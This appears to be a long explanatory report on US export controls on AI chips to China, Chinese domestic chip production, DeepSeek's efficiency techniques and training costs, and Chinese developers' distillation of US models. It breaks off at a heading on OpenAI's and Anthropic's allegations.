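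Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch discounted the allegations for possible errors, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gave 530,000. The second estimate started from dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, so dealers can advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by their likely sales and got about 700,000.

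The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI puts it anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, which explains much of the final estimate's wide range. Customs data suggests that the trade is large. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)). An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would equal over a million H100s, well above Epoch's median. But the count may include H20s and other chips that Nvidia sold legally before Washington restricted them.

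Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same chips bought legally. Nvidia won't service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips as a class in October 2022. Its rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted the chip a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

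The 2023 rule relied on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024)). A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

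The Trump administration first tightened the controls on China and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. In January 2026 it set terms for selling China the H200, which has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory. The terms (Federal Register, 2026) cap shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the country. Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese developers under these terms, partly because Beijing held up imports.

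Chinese companies could still rent computing power. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. After exporters asked whether this requirement had lapsed along with the Biden framework, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to import restricted chips into its own Malaysian data centre, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

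That distinction was hard to defend. In May, Noah Tan predicted that Washington would have to restrict cloud access if it kept trying to deny China frontier AI (*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a US agency began documenting Chinese firms' legal rentals of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). By 12 November, the House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access, and Chinese firms were rushing to secure computing capacity before they lost access, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

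### What the November rule requires

The administration acted before Congress did. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, BIS issued it after a scandal at Nvidia, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

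Press reports often say that the rule treats remote access as an export. Legally it is narrower, because it controls what happens to the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from a law firm, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that two things are true:

- the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, in aggregate, to the customers the rule covers;
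- those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

If a Singaporean company wants to install 2,000 B200s in Japan and rent them to Tencent, its supplier needs a licence, because the rule applies worldwide. If the company first rents the chips to Japanese customers and switches to Tencent a year later, the switch can itself require a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

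An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 300 B200s. This is tiny by the standards of frontier training. xAI opened its first Colossus site in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the threshold. Even DeepSeek's V3, famous for how little computing power it needed, trained on 2,048 H800s, which would exceed the limit almost three times over. Researchers can still rent enough for experiments and small models, but a Chinese company can no longer rent a frontier training cluster without a US licence.

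Splitting a cluster between buildings isn't enough to avoid the threshold, because the rule counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it could work for serving users, since each copy of a finished model needs relatively few chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and serve users from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

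A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS cites the risk of smuggling. But the rule exempts qualifying companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one. The American company still needs a licence if it plans to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

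Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new Nvidia chips. That is a serious threat to a data centre operator, but because of the 90-day period, much of the rented capacity may still be running in early December. The models that Chinese companies released in November are little evidence of the rule's effects.

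### How much will Chinese companies lose?

Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). ChinaTalk's figures imply 36 percent. If Chinese firms lost all of this overseas computing power and other customers took over the chips, the rest of the world would have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms, up from about six times.

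That is close to a worst case, because BIS can grant licences and small rentals remain legal. But the effect on growth could be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that rented capacity would rise from one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million equals all the chips that ChinaTalk counted inside China. The institute also expected rented chips to provide about a third of Chinese computing power at the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). These projections imply a total of more than eight million, which would require supply inside China to grow very quickly too.

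Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of its models. The next day, Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target, though it was still assessing the rule. These warnings deserve some weight because executives have good reason not to alarm shareholders, though they may also want something outside the company to blame for future delays.

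Suppliers and lenders have already reacted. At least two companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips have stopped supplying South-east Asian buyers, and bankers have paused a $480 million loan for chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it holds some licences for them. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who thinks Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they may have to rent computing power from Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu, which compete with them.

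### Do the controls work?

The case for the controls is that computing power limits Chinese developers and that they can't easily replace American chips. Citing the Institute for Progress, David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in one year would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also have more capacity than everything in ChinaTalk's table combined.

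Most of the evidence that the shortage affects Chinese models comes from the people who build them. Liang at DeepSeek, Lin at Alibaba and Lau at Tencent have all complained about it, in different settings over most of a year. They have an interest in looser controls, but Lin was telling a Chinese audience that China's industry would struggle to catch up, so he was probably not trying to lobby Washington. Nobody has measured how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Chinese developers have mostly stayed four to eight months behind with about a sixth of the computing power, so any effect of the controls on the finished models has so far been modest.

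Critics of the controls make two arguments that don't fit together well. One is that the controls leak, and the evidence for this is strong. Chinese firms have gained about as much computing capacity from smuggling as from legal imports, and more from renting than from either. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that even Chinese universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips, although it identified only 56 of them over seven months. Leaks on this scale explain why the controls have done less than intended, but they are also an argument for better enforcement.

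The other argument is that the controls push China to make its own chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* uses Huawei as its main example. After Washington cut the company off, it developed its own technology and in 2023 released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Leaky controls weaken the push to make chips at home, since a company that can rent B200s in Malaysia has less reason to put up with worse Chinese ones. The November rule gives Chinese companies a much stronger reason to use domestic chips.

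The H200 sales partly tested Huang's argument and did not support it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the decision to allow them would help Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to change Beijing's push for home-grown chips. Beijing has since held back a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. If the Chinese government wants self-reliance even when Washington is willing to sell, the controls can explain only part of the push, perhaps mainly how fast companies go along with it.

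Both sides of this debate have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, competes with the Chinese laboratories. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington stopped smuggling and unlicensed renting and also ended H200 sales, the American advantage in computing power would double in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. After that, the ratio would depend mostly on Chinese factories, rising to 17:1 by 2030 if they expand slowly or falling to 5:1 if they expand quickly.

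## Can Chinese-made chips fill the gap?

Chinese-made chips can replace some of the computing power that US rules cut off, but far from all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is a little less than the capacity Chinese firms were renting abroad at the start of the year. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s that year. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

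### Making the chip

Design is the stage of chipmaking where Chinese firms have the fewest problems. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, designs the Zhenwu series. Cambricon and Moore Threads compete with both. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes an industry debate over whether to build graphics processing units (GPUs), the versatile chips Nvidia is known for, or specialised chips that do fewer kinds of calculation.

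Chinese chips fall behind first in manufacturing, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is practically the only maker of machines that use it. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures most of Huawei's chips, uses older machines and builds up each fine pattern in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030, because China probably won't have advanced machines of its own before then.

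Yield is the share of dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, that work. SMIC's yield was reportedly below 50 percent in mid-2025, against 90 percent at TSMC on a comparable process, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. That implies a D of about 0.0026 per mm². At the same defect rate, 35 percent of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 18 percent of 665 mm² dies.

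Those are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's current Ascend 950 and its predecessor, the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which sold Huawei about $500 million of wafers through a shell company. Now that Huawei depends much more on SMIC, it has switched to smaller dies, probably because it couldn't get enough working large ones.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint for now. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea dominate the supply, along with Micron in the United States. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in large quantities. In Epoch's estimate, the memory for Huawei's 1.5 million chips comes from four sources:

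- 750,000 chips use slower memory of a more common type;
- 430,000 use stockpiled foreign memory or memory smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 use foreign memory smuggled in 2026.

Epoch admits that its smuggling figures are speculative, since it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But memory is almost certainly scarce. By September, Chinese chipmakers had raised the prices of their new AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory costs rose, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

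China is strongest at packaging, where a factory joins the logic dies and memory into a finished chip. TSMC leads in the largest and most complex packages, but companies such as JCET have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers. Huawei will need that experience because it plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, while SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package, which means one fault can ruin a more expensive product.

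### How the finished chips compare

The table uses specifications from Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman, and Wccftech's *Alibaba targets Nvidia Hopper with Zhenwu M890 AI chip*.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 at 16 bits | 3.2 | 700 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 4.0 | – |
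| Alibaba Zhenwu M890 | 600 at 16 bits | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits; 1,979 at 8 bits | 3.3 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 at 16 bits | 8.0 | 1,200 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, has less computing power than the 910C it replaces, mainly because its dies are smaller. It equals about half an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the 910C. But the 950DT has faster memory and can directly process the 8-bit numbers that many developers now use, which the 910C can't. It should therefore be more useful than its H100 equivalent suggests, particularly for running finished models.

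Alibaba's chips are harder to judge. T-Head claims that the Zhenwu V900, which goes on sale in early 2027, has three times the performance of the M890 (*Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026)). If "performance" means 16-bit arithmetic, which it may not, the V900 would reach about 1,800 trillion operations per second, not far below a B200 from 2024. Alibaba had delivered 560,000 Zhenwu chips to more than 400 customers by May 2026, according to NDTV's *Alibaba’s New AI Chip Adds Another Option To China’s Domestic Alternatives*, but many of these are probably older models. The Zhenwu 810E, which T-Head unveiled in January, was reportedly comparable to Nvidia's weak H20 (TrendForce).

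### Matching an Nvidia cluster

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 B200s using Ascend 910Cs. On paper it needs

10,000 × 2,250 ÷ 752 ≈ 30,000 chips

The B200s would draw 10 megawatts and the Ascends 21, excluding cooling and networking. Over a year of continuous use, the extra 11 megawatts would come to about 96 million kilowatt-hours.

The real difference is probably larger. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, while the specifications imply 76 percent. If B200s come as close to their specified performance as H100s do, the developer needs about 38,000 Ascends and 27 megawatts. The chips are harder to get than the power. Even going by the specifications, the developer would need 300,000 Ascends to match 100,000 B200s, or about 70 percent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

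The chips also have to work together, and Huawei links them in systems it calls SuperPoDs. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times as much computing power as Nvidia's next system. It would also have 56.8 times as many chips, so each Nvidia GPU would have the computing power of more than eight Ascends. Nvidia was then counting each package as two GPUs, so the ratio by package, as in the table, is about 17 to one.

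All 72 chips in Nvidia's system can communicate with each other at full speed. Huawei links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips has to share connections that may be congested. Software can reduce the problem by assigning tasks that exchange a lot of data to nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well this works.

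Customers are buying the systems anyway. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its earlier 910C systems, which hold up to 384 chips each, and had begun to deploy the 950 version (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). It has also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. The new system for that chip has 4,096 chips, according to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026), but a year earlier Huawei had planned one with 15,488. The smaller system may be only one of several versions, or Huawei may have found the larger one impractical.

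### Which models have developers trained on them?

Running a finished model is much easier for Chinese chips than training a new one. If one copy of a finished model fails, the others can keep serving users. In a training run, all the chips wait for each other's results, so a faulty chip or a software bug can stop the whole run.

Software has been the biggest obstacle. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, had more than a decade's head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers complain that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

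Other developers have trained models on Chinese chips. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. More recently, Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips. Huawei trains its own Pangu models on Ascend, but as of mid-2025 the runs it had disclosed used only several thousand chips. Alibaba says it trained its next-generation Qwen on in-house chips, according to Global Times. If it used them for the whole training run, this would be the strongest evidence so far that domestic chips can train a model near the frontier.

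These models are still exceptions. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The share has probably fallen since then, because Western chips have become harder to import. ByteDance and Tencent have planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei now divides its products in a similar way. The 950PR, with the slower memory, is for processing the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is for training and for generating the answer, which requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

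### Beijing's part in the shortage

About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. They have about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, which is a third of the total ChinaTalk counted inside China and more than two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. The US government had licensed H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, so the immediate obstacle for these chips was the Chinese government.

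Beijing has let in some H200 chips. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each over the previous few months. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing won't let companies bring those chips home, and the November rule on overseas data centres has made them much harder to use abroad, because companies may now need a further US licence.

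Reuters attributes the policy to concern about dependence on US technology, though the industry ministry and the NDRC did not answer its questions about the imports. The concern is reasonable, because Washington has changed the rules for the H20 and H200 several times and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments.

Beijing has also issued guidance barring foreign chips from state-funded data centres, according to *Alibaba unveils AI chip in bid to counter Nvidia*. In May 2025, after the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might violate American export law, the Chinese commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might violate Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* points out that the Chinese statute doesn't define such help and offers no waiver. A company that drops Huawei to comply with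 the US measures could therefore face penalties in China, although courts have rarely applied that provision.

All this raises Chinese developers' costs and delays their work. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Buying Chinese chips is often slow. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues.

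Keeping H200s out does little to increase Chinese chip production this year, because Chinese chipmakers lack factory capacity and memory rather than customers. The import limits could still help in the longer run, since guaranteed sales make it safer to invest in new factories, and developers who have to use Ascend will find faults that Huawei can fix. In the meantime, the limits make it harder for companies that are short of chips to get them.

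### Could Chinese chipmakers catch up by 2030?

Blablová and Rahman argued in July 2025 that China was not about to overtake the West in computing power. They wrote that the specifications of Chinese chips were improving quickly, but that manufacturing limits and poor software would keep China at least one hardware generation behind, and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI now thinks it produced twice as many. That total overstates what China can make on its own, because much of the production relied on dies from Taiwan's TSMC and on Korean memory.

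Epoch's newer forecast is also pessimistic. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about one million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, the share would rise to 11 percent. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

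Huawei replies that individual chips are the wrong comparison. In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, Xu argues that foreign companies may build better chips but "still cannot build a supernode like Huawei's". Larger systems help Huawei get more out of weak chips, but they don't increase its chip supply. Epoch AI expects it to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough to fill 39 of its largest SuperPoDs. Together, the chips would have the arithmetic speed of about 160,000 H100s, only 1.6 times that of xAI's first Colossus site.

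Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are free of US controls, so China can pursue this more easily than advanced lithography. But the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack logic on a much finer process by 2028.

Better software is a stronger reason to doubt Epoch's conclusion. Epoch AI notes that changes to the software for running models can alter performance on identical hardware by more than a factor of ten. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to look for such gains, and many publish their work, so Huawei can use it to improve its next chips. The real gap could then become much smaller than the nominal 25-fold difference in output. But Nvidia can also improve its software, and it already has the better system and more developers working on it.

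Chinese chipmakers can also be useful without catching up with Nvidia. One million H100 equivalents a year, made without foreign memory, would replace the rented capacity that Chinese firms may now lose. But Epoch doesn't expect Huawei to reach that level until 2028, when Nvidia could be producing almost a hundred times as much.

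## How do Chinese developers stay close with less computing power?

Chinese developers stay close partly by designing models that do less arithmetic for each word and take up less memory, and they publish much of how they do it. They also benefit from following US developers, because they can repeat what has already worked and train on the answers of US models. In 2026 US developers set out to stop them from training on those answers, and by late November had partly succeeded.

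### Using a small part of a large model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. The model then adds up the outputs of those experts and doesn't run the others for that token.

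DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for each token, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V4-Pro uses a smaller share, 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3 percent, as DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The hard part is spreading tokens evenly across the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others get little training. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven loads, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowers an expert's score after each training step if it received too many tokens and raises it if it received too few.

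This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert has to stay loaded in memory in case the router picks it. That is a problem for developers who want to use Huawei's chips, because Huawei's worst shortage is of fast memory. Several of the other techniques therefore aim to reduce memory use.

### Remembering less, in smaller numbers

To write the next token, a model looks back at the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token, and so does the computation needed to search it. In very long texts, attention takes up the most computing power.

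V3 stores a compressed version of these numbers and rebuilds what it needs. V4 alternates between two further methods. In some layers it merges the entries for every four tokens into one, then reads only the merged entries most relevant to the current token, plus the most recent tokens in full. In other layers it compresses the entries much more heavily and reads all of them. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. Its cache is about 2 percent of the size of a common older design's, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. The savings are much smaller for short texts, which have little cache to compress.

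Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and each number takes half the space. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and rounding errors can build up over a long training run. DeepSeek therefore used them for most of V3's heavy multiplication and kept more sensitive steps at higher precision. V4 stores each of its experts' parameters in four bits. Current chips don't calculate faster with 4-bit parameters, but the experts take up half as much memory as they would with 8-bit ones.

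One saving was a direct response to US export rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slow connections between chips, so it wrote software that keeps the chips calculating while they wait for data from each other. This hides most of the delay.

### Training on problems a computer can mark

After a model has learned to predict text, developers can improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests are especially useful because a computer can easily mark the model's work.

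DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same problem several times. It then rates each attempt against the others:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and each success earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successes get about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Earlier methods trained a second large network to predict the reward, and the group average makes that network unnecessary.

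If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so it must already be fairly capable. The method also requires a reliable way to mark the answers, which is much harder to find for a legal argument than for a sum. Within those limits, the method works well. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to build R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less to train, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025).

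### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million pay for?

A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the training software works out how to correct it (*MoRE* (2026) uses this accounting). The rule leaves out part of the work of attention. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

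6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3 uses about one-eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This saves computing power, but less than 18-fold, because a model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would probably also have been better.

DeepSeek's training run for V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, including a small amount of further training. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which put the cost at $5.576 million. This covers one successful run, and DeepSeek said in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people mistook this for the cost of developing R1, the model that alarmed investors a month later.

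Those exclusions are large. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, too, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The figure also excludes salaries and counts the hardware as a two-month rental. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $36 million. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, and the listed costs don't include training that R1 model.

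The V4 report gives the figures needed for the same calculation:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

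Training V4-Flash took about a quarter fewer operations than training V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro took three times as many operations as V3. At V3's speed per chip, training it would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at the same rental rate. A cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed more than five months. Efficient methods make such a run affordable, but DeepSeek still needs many chips to finish it in a reasonable time.

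### The advantage of going second

A developer who knows that something is possible can skip many of the experiments that failed for whoever did it first. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024 and kept most of the method secret, but several competitors had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 perhaps ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

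Epoch AI concluded that such spillovers probably couldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The gap between individual companies is about that large, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that followers still have to find out a lot for themselves.

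Epoch AI also doubts that scarcity makes Chinese researchers more inventive than their US rivals. A chip shortage is a good reason to try risky ideas that might save computing power, and DeepSeek has come up with several. But testing whether an idea works in large models takes chips, and US companies can pay researchers more. Reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came from Google.

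The essay is more optimistic about distillation, which it thinks could cut the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions or shows how to complete tasks, and developers train a "student" model on the results. The teacher may have needed a lot of computing power to learn how to solve a problem, but the student can learn from the finished solution. US companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

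The method has two main forms. A developer that has the teacher's parameters can have the student write an answer, then compare the student's probabilities for each token with the teacher's. DeepSeek did this for V4, training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding and then training a single model to match them. A customer of a closed US model usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information but can still be very useful.

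It is unclear how useful distillation is. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a competition mathematics test, compared with R1's 80 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tasks their developers chose than on others. To reason well across many settings, a model generally needs its own reinforcement learning, which requires chips and practice tasks as well as a teacher model.

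Chinese researchers have openly described distilling US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages. The distillation described in these papers is on a far smaller scale than US companies now allege.

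### What do OpenAI and Anthropic allege?

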